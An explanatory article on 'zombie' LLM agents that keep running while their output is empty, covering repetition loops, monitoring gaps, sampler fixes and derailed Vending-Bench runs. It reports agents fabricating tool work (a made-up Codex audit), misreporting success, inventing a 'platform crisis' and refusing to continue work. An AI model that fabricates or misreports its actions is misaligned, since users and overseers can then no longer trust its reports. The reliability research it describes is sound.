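# Zombie agents: detecting language-model agents that stay active after their output has stopped meaning anything

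## What a zombie agent is and how it differs from a slow or crashed one

A zombie agent is a program built on a large language model that keeps producing text or actions, and spending money, even though its output has stopped serving or describing its task over a sustained stretch. Ordinary monitoring tests whether a program runs and responds, so it catches crashed and frozen programs well but can miss a zombie agent, which still does both.

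A bug report against Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, gives a small example. A user asked for an edit to a file. The agent called a text-replacement tool, but the text it tried to replace did not exactly match anything in the file, so the tool reported zero occurrences. The agent read the file again, tried an edit with the same fault and got the same result. It kept repeating these steps, and only an iteration limit or the user could stop it. Nothing had crashed, so a check on the process would have shown it running normally. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this report and 254 others in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, and they describe an agent in such a loop as "still active but unproductive".

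### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model running in a loop with an ordinary program called the harness. The model reads text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It can only write, so the harness gives it text to read and acts on what it writes. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in an agreed format, such as "replace this text in this file", and the harness carries it out. The harness then adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next token, including the instructions, its own earlier output and the tools' replies. The model reads the updated context and writes its next step.

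Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent's run will take or what it will cost, since the model decides at each step what to do next. Harnesses therefore come with limits, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as the usual ones. A cap on turns will end a run that goes in circles, but it will also end a useful run that reaches the same count, and it can't be used to tell the two apart before then.

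### Five conditions

An agent that has delivered nothing useful for ten minutes may be in any of five conditions.

| Condition | What is happening | What a monitor sees | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | The process has ended, or the session cannot continue | No signal, or an error on every request | An error message or silence |
| Slow | Steps finish, but late | Signals arrive; the count of completed steps rises slowly | A delay, then useful results |
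| Waiting by design | The next move belongs to a person, another agent or a queue | Signals arrive; the task's status names the wait | A question, a request for approval, or nothing yet |
| Stalled | The agent is alive and reporting but completes no steps | Signals arrive; the count stands still | "Working", with nothing new |
| Active but empty | Steps finish and contribute nothing | Signals arrive; the count rises; token use continues | Text and actions that look like work |

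Only the last of these is a zombie agent. The boundaries between the others can be unclear. In another Gemini-CLI report, the program kept running, but after one error every later prompt produced the same error. Chen and colleagues count that as a crash because the session was unusable. A report against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a stall. A shell command timed out and the harness killed its main process, but a child process survived and held the output channel open. The harness kept waiting for the output to end, which never happened, while the screen still showed that the agent was working.

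Existing tools can separate the first four conditions fairly well. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to report their state to a server. The server marks an agent unreachable when its heartbeats (small messages sent at fixed intervals) stop arriving. It has separate states for tasks that await input or approval, and it can mark an agent stalled when a counter of completed steps has not risen for a set time. But that counter rises with every completed model call, tool call or message. The Gemini-CLI agent made tool calls on each pass through its loop, so its counter would have kept rising. The server also cannot check the content of an agent's work, because the protocol keeps prompts and outputs out of status messages to protect sensitive content.

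How common is each condition? Chen and colleagues' 255 reports come from Codex, Gemini-CLI and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They sorted them by what the user saw:

- 108 silent errors, in which the run looks normal and the result is wrong
- 71 crashes
- 34 cases of an error message in place of normal output
- 33 retry loops
- 9 hangs

Silent errors and retry loops, both of which leave the agent looking busy, make up 55% of the total. That figure does not measure how many agents turn into zombies, because a silent error may be a single bad result and a failure that nobody noticed was never reported. The researchers also kept only bugs that depended on a particular response from the model, which excludes hangs with other causes, such as network trouble.

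Their data also show that the harness affects which condition a fault produces. When a model passed a badly formed value to a tool in LangChain, 11 of 12 cases ended in a crash, because LangChain often lets the underlying exception through. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another try, and 13 of 29 such cases became retry loops while 7 became crashes. A harness that returns more errors to the model may crash less and, for the same reason, produce more agents that keep running without making progress.

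### What counts as empty

An agent's output can be meaningless because it is repetitive, incoherent, or fluent but without any basis in what the agent was given or did. These failures overlap, but each leaves different traces.

Repetition means that an agent keeps producing the same or nearly the same text or action. In one Codex report, an agent started a helper agent and gave it a copy of its own context, with a note that the next message would be the helper's task. The helper ignored the note, mistook the copied context for its own instructions, and tried to start helpers in turn. Chen and colleagues note that verbatim repeats are easy to detect, but the same action repeated in a different form can be hard to detect.

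Incoherence means that successive statements or steps no longer follow from one another or from the task. One example comes from Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. The project's second phase added an AI chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* quotes a message from that phase headed "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". The message is laid out like a business report, with a list of "ultimate completion metrics" that puts the firm's growth at "$0 → $527+infinite pipeline" and its reach at "4 continents transcendent", but it contains nothing a shopkeeper could act on. By Anthropic's account, the business still did significantly better in this phase than in the first. An agent's messages can therefore turn to nonsense in one place while useful work continues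 in another, and any judgment of the whole agent has to consider both.

The hardest form to spot is fluent text that nobody can trace to anything the agent was given or a tool returned. In another Codex report, the agent wrote what read like a careful audit, describing how it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of those calls. Chen and colleagues found 20 cases in which a model made up an observation or a state of affairs, and in 18 of them the user got no warning.

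*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small feasibility study, instead sorts an agent's reasoning into on track, looping, drifting and stuck. Looping corresponds to repetition, and drifting, in which steps lose their relevance to the task, falls under incoherence as defined above. There is no category for invented work. A judge who reads only the steps could easily rate an agent that makes up a new check at every step as on track, because each check seems to add new evidence.

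### Gray failure

Engineers who run large data centres faced a version of this problem before it appeared in language models. Components can fail partially, for example by dropping some network packets at random, but much fault-tolerant design assumes that they either work or stop. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to define this condition.

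Their model has an app that uses a system, and an observer inside the system that watches for faults so that repair can begin. If neither detects a problem, there is no failure, or only a fault too slight to matter yet. If both detect a problem, repair soon follows, as after an ordinary crash. If the observer detects a problem before any app does, it provides useful early warning. Gray failure is the remaining case, in which at least one app detects a problem but the observer does not, so the app is affected and no repair starts. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability.

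In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe problems with their outside network connections, for instance because of a faulty driver. The manager that detected failures still received the machines' heartbeats through the host computer, so it detected no problem, and nothing was done until a customer complained. In another incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug kept this from being reported to the manager that assigned it data. The server crashed under new writes, rebooted without gaining any space, received more writes and crashed again. Huang and colleagues recommended monitoring several vital signs instead of a single heartbeat, and measuring something close to what users experience.

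For an agent, the observer is the status page and the app is whoever relies on the agent's work. Steinder and Franke make this connection using the code 200, which a web server returns to report success. A standard health probe cannot tell a 200 response with a correct answer from one with a wrong answer. They add that operating systems accept a process's report on itself as true, and that agents under pressure can report success that never happened. Khan and Khan describe a similar problem with human operators, who may assume that an agent is making progress because it is still generating text.

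Agent failures can be harder to detect than server failures because the user often has only the agent's prose to go on. The apps in the 2017 paper have measurements, such as response times and failed disk operations, so sooner or later one of them registers a fault. If the Codex user had believed the story about the developer tools, neither the user nor the monitor would have seen anything wrong, and the case would not have been a gray failure by the 2017 definition, even though the work had not been done. Detecting a case like that requires another source of evidence, the harness's own record of which tools ran. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites an eight-week study of a production system that found the same pattern of errors described as plausible successes.

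### Why one wrong answer is not enough

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the term gray failure to networks of language-model agents. To qualify, an agent must stay available and follow the communication protocol while its ability to solve tasks shows a sustained drop from its nominal level. A single wrong answer does not count, because healthy agents also make mistakes.

Suppose a healthy agent gets one step in ten wrong, and its errors are independent. Over fifty steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, so an alarm that went off at any error would go off in nearly every healthy run. The chance that ten given steps are all wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Real errors are not independent, because an agent reads its earlier steps and one mistake can lead to another. Healthy agents will therefore have long streaks of errors more often than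 that figure suggests, but a long streak is still much stronger evidence of a zombie agent than a single error.

Output also has to be compared with the agent's normal behaviour. An agent that checks a mailbox every minute may write "no new mail" all night and be working correctly, but the same line repeated by an agent that should be fixing a bug is a bad sign. How long a stretch counts as sustained depends on the unit. *MeshHeal* treats an agent's condition as fixed within a task and free to change between tasks, so it gathers evidence task by task. Someone watching a single run that lasts for hours has to count in steps or tokens.

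Gray failure is also a broader term than zombie agent. Chen, Lin and colleagues created it in their experiments by having degraded agents answer with a weaker model. Such an agent gives worse answers but still does some of its work. A zombie agent is the extreme case of gray failure, in which the agent's work contributes nothing.

### Other uses of the name

"Zombie agent" is not a settled name for this condition. The meaning given above appears in trade writing. *The Hidden Crisis in AI Agents*, an article by the monitoring vendor Agent Status, applies the name to an agent that returns meaningless responses, such as one that has hit a rate limit and politely asks everyone to try again. Research papers on the condition mostly use other terms, including "silent error", "retry loop", "reasoning degradation" and "gray failure".

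Another vendor, ClevAgent, uses the name in *Three AI Agent Failure Modes That Traditional Monitoring Will Never Catch* for a program whose working thread hung on a network request while a separate thread kept reporting to the health check that the program was healthy. That agent counts as stalled in the table above. ClevAgent calls an agent that keeps repeating the same steps and using tokens a "runaway loop".

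Other sources use "zombie" to describe a problem of ownership. JumpCloud's *What Are Zombie Agents?* describes an orphaned process that keeps querying its data sources and generating text with nobody to receive it, though the text might still be sensible. Lyzr uses "orphaned agent" for one without a clear owner and "zombie agent" for one that keeps running after people have lost effective control of it. Its glossary uses "semantic livelock" for agents that keep generating output or calling tools without meaningful progress. "Livelock" comes from concurrent programming, where it means that processes keep reacting to one another without any of them making progress.

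Two research papers use "zombie" in still other ways. *Taming “Zombie” Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for members of a team of agents that have become unreliable, perhaps only temporarily. Its method, AgentRevive, keeps some of these agents on standby in case they recover. *Zombie Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that an attacker has taken over through their stored memory. Such an agent may work coherently and well on the attacker's behalf.

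## How a model gets locked into repeating itself

In the simplest case, an agent stays active without producing anything meaningful because its model starts repeating itself within a single reply. The model writes the same sentence over and over until it reaches its token limit, and the harness receives a steady flow of tokens the whole time.

### From one copy to a loop

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token from this distribution. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. The chosen token joins the context, and the model computes a new distribution.

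Text already in the context changes the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. If the context ends "I love oranges. I love", the model will usually give "oranges" a higher probability than it did the first time, because "oranges" has already followed "I love" once. This copying helps keep names and technical terms consistent through a document. Researchers usually attribute it to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

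Each time a model repeats a sentence, another repetition becomes more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies until it levelled off. Even strings of random tokens showed the effect, but ordinary sentences started from a higher probability and climbed faster. A model's own sentences are especially prone to this because a sampler that picks probable tokens produces sentences that start from a high probability.

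Larger and newer models behave the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies and in most models kept rising slowly after that. By the end, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop ranged from roughly 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to tens of millions to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

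A model gets locked into repeating itself partly because of which earlier tokens it draws on. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave most of its attention to the very first tokens of the context and to the most recent ones. Once copies of the same passage fill the recent text, the model draws mostly on those copies. Its uncertainty about the next token drops to near zero, and its internal state at a given word becomes almost identical from one copy to the next.

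A loop is much easier to escape at its start. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found that 26.6% fell into loops under greedy decoding. They went back to the point where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell to 10.8%.

### How long a loop lasts

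Once a loop is under way, its length depends on the chance of copying every token correctly. If each token has a probability of 0.999 of continuing the loop, a 20-token phrase repeats in full with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The expected number of further copies is that figure divided by the chance of failure, 0.98 / 0.02, or about 50. Small changes in the per-token figure have a large effect:

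| Probability per token | Chance of one more full copy | Expected further copies | Chance of lasting another 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.1 | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 | Practically none |
| 0.999 | 98% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 500 | 74% |

Each time the chance of leaving the loop falls by a factor of ten, the loop lasts about ten times as long. Someone reading the output couldn't tell whether the chance of staying in the loop was 0.999 or 0.9999, but at 0.999 the loop will probably end by itself, while at 0.9999 it will probably run to the limit.

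The table assumes a constant probability, but real loops become harder to leave as they go on. Chen and Wang account for this by multiplying the actual probabilities along the loop, which a researcher can compute without waiting for a loop to occur. They also show that if the chance of escape shrinks fast enough with each repetition, a loop may never end, even though escape is possible at every token.

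### Why loops returned with reasoning models

Loops were a familiar fault of early models such as GPT-2 and became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. They came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped most often, in 76% of its responses.

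Duan and colleagues built a harder test, LoopBench, out of 700 problems that call for long, exact work. Some ask for square roots or long division to many decimal places, and others are logic puzzles or the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between pegs under fixed rules. The researchers separated numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Six reasoning models appear in both studies:

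| Model | AIME, greedy decoding (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, random sampling (Duan and colleagues) | Statement loops only, LoopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 62% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 50% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% | 13% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 30% | 6% |

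How often a model loops depends on the task. With the same random sampling, none of these six looped on more than 10% of AIME problems. Commercial models looped less often on LoopBench, from about 5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their reasoning modes to 23% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models loop.

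Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, produced statement loops on under 1% of LoopBench problems and numerical loops on 19%. Reasoning training therefore seems to have brought back statement loops, while numerical loops had persisted without it.

Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in learning. Many small reasoning models learn by imitating the written reasoning of a larger "teacher" model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so OpenThinker3-1.5B must have learned some of that behaviour incorrectly.

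They propose that the student learns easy moves better than hard ones. Reasoning texts contain many moves that repeat earlier work, such as restating a fact or starting again, and these are easier to imitate than the step that advances a proof. To test this, they trained a small model to find its way through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples took the right branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell which branch is right will divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The trained model did get stuck in this way, reaching the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random.

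Evidence from a real model is consistent with this. When asked about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B began well but then kept repeating that each word is its pair in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did. This test used only one problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their graph task leaves out much of what happens in real reasoning.

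Most models looped more on harder problems, as expected from this account. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

### Loops of meaning

A model can also repeat its reasoning without repeating its words. In another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times it made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again, and it got out of this loop only by making a different mistake.

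A model often starts repeating ideas before it repeats exact wording. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal state at the time and found that it cycled through the same few groups, in different wording, before any text repeated. Many of these sentences began with words like "Wait" or "But" and expressed doubt about the work so far. At this stage, a probe that reads the internal state can sometimes give warning, but a program that looks for repeated text will find nothing.

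The two kinds also differ in how a model might get out. Near-certain copying sustains a verbatim loop, so a single unexpected token may break it. In a loop of meaning, the model returns to the same idea even though its wording already varies. Pipis and colleagues reproduced something similar in their graph task by giving a model five branches that it should have tried equally often. The model slightly favoured the same few branches on each return, so under greedy decoding it kept revisiting them and reached the goal in only 44% of runs. When the training examples favoured branches not yet tried, it succeeded every time. That suggests a remedy in training, although these experiments don't show that it works for a full-sized reasoning model.

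### The dispute over causes

Errors in learning are one of several explanations for loops. An older explanation is repetition in the training text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on batches of text sorted by repetitiveness and found that more repetitive batches went with more repetitive output. They also reduced the model's attention to repeated words during training, and the results supported a causal link.

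Other researchers look for the cause in the trained network's copying circuits, such as induction heads. This explanation overlaps with the first, because the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form and how well they work.

Decoding settings also affect how often a model loops. With its network unchanged, the Llama model that Lee and colleagues tested looped in 26.6% of texts under greedy decoding but in only 5.9% under random sampling. Changing the network also affected the rate, which rose to about 63% under greedy decoding after the researchers removed parts of the network to save memory and briefly retrained it.

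In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026), Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models to see how far the first two accounts could be told apart. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, and then repeats the step using only the latest two tokens. It does this from 96 random starts and records how often the model ends on a token that it then keeps repeating. In eight of the models, many starts ended on one such token.

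The most informative comparison is between Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, which are similar in size and design, come from the same laboratory, and were trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. Pythia got stuck on a self-repeating token in 43% of starts and GPT-Neo in 5%. The difference persisted in larger versions of both models. Training text and size therefore do not fully determine how often a model gets stuck. The census does not isolate the other causes, because the two model families also differ in details such as their training schedules.

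The census also cannot refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training text and observed the effect. Its measure is far removed from the loops that agents get stuck in. In four of six models, the self-repeating tokens disappeared once the model could read 16 tokens instead of two, and a nine-token prompt was enough to change the result. Nobody has yet established how the measure relates to repetition in ordinary output.

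The accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because they concern different stages. Training text and copying circuits help explain why a repeated phrase becomes more probable, and errors in learning help explain why a reasoning model starts looping. The sampler affects whether the model can stop.

### Temperature and truncation

The most common precaution is to raise the temperature, a number by which the sampler divides the logits. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. But the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, because randomness can get a model out of a loop without teaching it the right next step. Numerical loops on LoopBench persisted even at a temperature of 1.

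Most samplers also discard improbable tokens before they draw, which keeps nonsense out of the text. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.95, it reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler can only choose that token. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. When every position in the phrase is locked, the chance of another copy is exactly 1, so random sampling cannot end the loop.

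In their measurements, top-p sampling at 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the repeated passages locked, depending on the model, and sampling without truncation left none locked. Lowering the temperature can make this worse. If the sampler applies a temperature of 0.7 before it truncates, a probability of about 0.82 is enough to lock a position.

Removing truncation helps less in practice than this suggests. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6. With the model's usual truncation, 59 looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 53 without truncation. The chance of escaping a loop is tiny, so the model is unlikely to escape within a limited number of tokens. Also raising the temperature to 1 cut the number of looping outputs to 24. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same change cut it from 54 to none, but the share of outputs that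 contained at least 90% of the requested items fell from 53% to 23%.

### Repetition penalties

A sampler can instead lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each of them, a frequency penalty subtracts more for each earlier use, and a multiplicative penalty scales the logit down. If the penalty is capped, a strong enough loop will continue despite it. A presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked in ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models. A frequency penalty that counted over the whole context left none locked at the end of the test, because it kept growing as the loop continued. All the open models on LoopBench looped at the rates given above despite a multiplicative penalty of 1.1.

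Stronger penalties damage ordinary text, which has to reuse words. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 or more reduced loops in several cases. But at 1.30, a model that should have written "I cannot help with that" ended the sentence with "thus", because it had already used the standard wording.

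DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective because it penalises a token only if that token would extend an exact copy of earlier text. The penalty grows with the length of the copy. For a match of n tokens, the usual settings subtract 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻² from the logit, which is 1.4 for three tokens and about 70 for ten. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, measured how often models extended a repeated span of four or more tokens. DRY cut this rate by 47% across three small models. A control that disturbed the logits equally often, but without checking for copies, had almost no effect.

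To protect formatting, DRY stops counting a match at certain characters, including line breaks, colons and quotation marks. One of these characters appears every few tokens in JSON, a common format for tool calls, so matches stay short and the penalty stays small. Suppose a loop token has odds of 10,000 to 1. If the longest stretch without such a character is six tokens, the penalty can reach only 4.3, which reduces the odds to about 137 to 1. Top-p at 0.9 will still exclude every other token. With a stretch of eight tokens, the penalty can reach 13, which makes the loop token unlikely.

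Experiments by Chen and Wang closely matched this calculation. With DRY, 61% of passages stayed locked when the stretch was six tokens long, and 0.2% did when it was eight. In freely generated text, all 199 loops that continued despite DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

The proposed remedy is a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, whatever characters it contains. Adding it to DRY reduced the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the limit from 150 to 0.

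The two teams disagree about whether DRY harms performance. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss on tests of conversation, knowledge and mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points in smaller models. They attribute the drop to DRY's penalty on exact copies, since a derivation constantly reuses the same expressions. Accuracy recovered when they used their count-based penalty alone, and one output in 1,800 ran to the limit. The difference in model size may explain part of the disagreement, but neither team tested that.

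DRY also interferes with tasks that require repetition. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the completion rate fell from above 90% to about 10% with DRY on. Agents often have to copy text exactly, for instance to tell an editing tool which lines to replace, so operators should test DRY on such work before relying on it.

### Editing the stored attention state

A model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and reuses them instead of recomputing its whole context for every token, so a loop leaves copies in the cache as well as in the text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the output for falling variety and, when a loop persists, deletes the repeated part from the cache. The program keeps the opening instructions, a small sample of older text and some recent text without the repeats.

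LoopGuard was tested on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts written to cause loops (attackers can also provoke loops to waste computing resources). With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of runs looped, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. When a version pruned the cache constantly, about 80% of runs still looped, so the timing of the pruning mattered. LoopGuard did not hurt performance on a separate question-answering test, where it scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

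Those loop rates probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. A run counted as a loop only if it repeated itself and came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, so one that repeated itself for a while and then stopped would not have counted. The program can also miss runs that repeat the same ideas, because the wording keeps changing. It needs direct access to the cache, which an operator has when running an open model but usually not when renting one through a company's interface.

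## How degraded context turns into fluent but empty work

A run can also get worse over many steps even though each reply, read alone, is well written. At every step the model continues from the text in its context. If that text includes an error message in place of data, a fact that has since changed, or a mistake the agent made an hour earlier, the model may work exactly as it would with good text and still write a sensible continuation that has nothing to do with the task.

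### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traces one such case from start to finish. Wu's personal-assistant system has been working continuously on a single Mac since March 2026. It exchanges messages with its user through WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs, and sends digests written by language models. Over eight weeks, Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator still looked normal.

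One nightly job looked for common themes in about 290 notes. In its first stage, a model extracted points from the notes. In its second, a model combined the stored points into a report. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. Some text collected from the web contained a malformed Unicode character.
2. The program that packed the text into a request failed at that character and sent only part of the request.
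3. The next program along could not read the fragment and returned error 400, the standard code for a bad request.
4. The first stage printed this error on its standard output, the same channel that carried its results.
5. The calling program stored everything from that channel as results, so the store filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The second stage passed those lines to a model and asked for themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data).
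7. The system sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

There was no crisis. The model had instructions to find a pattern, and Wu suggests that trouble at a platform was the most probable story to fit a page of error codes. The most important fix was a single redirection in a shell script, which broke the chain at the fourth step by sending log messages to a separate channel.

Wu uses "fail-plausible" for this kind of failure, in which the system turns an internal error into coherent, fitting but false output. A gray failure gives the monitor no sign of the fault, while a fail-plausible one also gives the user a false sign of health. Four of the 22 incidents were of this kind, and one of them hardly involved a model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a backup program strung together leftover headings and recorded that a model had written the review. The result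 looked normal enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

All of this evidence comes from one system, described by Wu, who runs it. Claude helped to build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked how Wu classified the failures. The incident reports are public, so others can check the chains of events, but we can't tell from the numbers how common such failures are elsewhere. The collection also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the time it ended. People reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents, and an audit of the first 15 found that the system's existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance.

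### Stale and missing information

Text that was correct when it entered the context can still mislead the model later. In another of Wu's incidents, a monitoring program sent the user an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to grant a system program full access to the disk.

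Weeks later, while investigating a different fault, Wu found that missing disk permissions really were causing a problem elsewhere in the system. The model's reply was partly right by luck, but Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it at the time.

Accurate background information can also mislead a model if its source isn't labeled. An evening digest job received a list of the day's research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had shipped and announced a public release, citing an invented source. The version number in the announcement existed only in the project's internal change log.

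Other information is lost before it reaches the agent. The same digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider had reported that the free quota had run out, but three programs in turn shortened the error until only the code and its standard wording were left. Wu points out that the next reader of such a message is often another model, which may make up the missing explanation.

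A long run can produce more text than the model can read at once, so many harnesses drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, notes that this fits a long task into a short context at some risk to correctness. Suppose a summary records that an order is on its way, and the harness later drops the message confirming delivery. At every later step, the agent will read that the goods are still coming. It may wait for them or write polite reminders to the supplier, because nothing left in its context shows that the goods have arrived.

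### How agents derailed in Vending-Bench

Some of the best-known examples of derailed agents come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500 and was charged $2 a day. It had to find suppliers through a search engine, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It gave orders to a second agent, which did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from price, weekday, weather and random noise.

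Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing them. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. The agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 each did five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218. One person who played for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

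Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. The agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and, on the morning of that day, told its helper to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported that it couldn't find them. The agents often treated this report as a serious problem and tried to solve it, where a person would have waited or checked again.

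In its shortest run, Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever the agent did not use a tool, the harness sent it the same reminder to continue. The agent replied with refusals, then imitation police records, and then a notice that the business was impossible under the laws of physics.

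Other models failed differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and emailed every day, shortening its legal deadline from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before they came. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and hundreds of messages later it began to narrate its despair as a story. Within that story, it reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It then had the machine filled and made some sales.

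### Mistakes read back as evidence

An agent's own earlier statements and its tool results are both just text to the model. After Sonnet sent closure notices, its context contained several documents stating that the business was closed. The daily fee was evidence against this, but the agent treated each new charge as further proof of theft.

An agent can also get stuck repeating a message in the wrong format. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped making tool calls in the required format and instead wrote that it would use the tool. No tool ran, so the harness sent its reminder, and the agent wrote another announcement. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. A model tends to repeat text that already fills its context, so each failed announcement probably made the next one more likely, although Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

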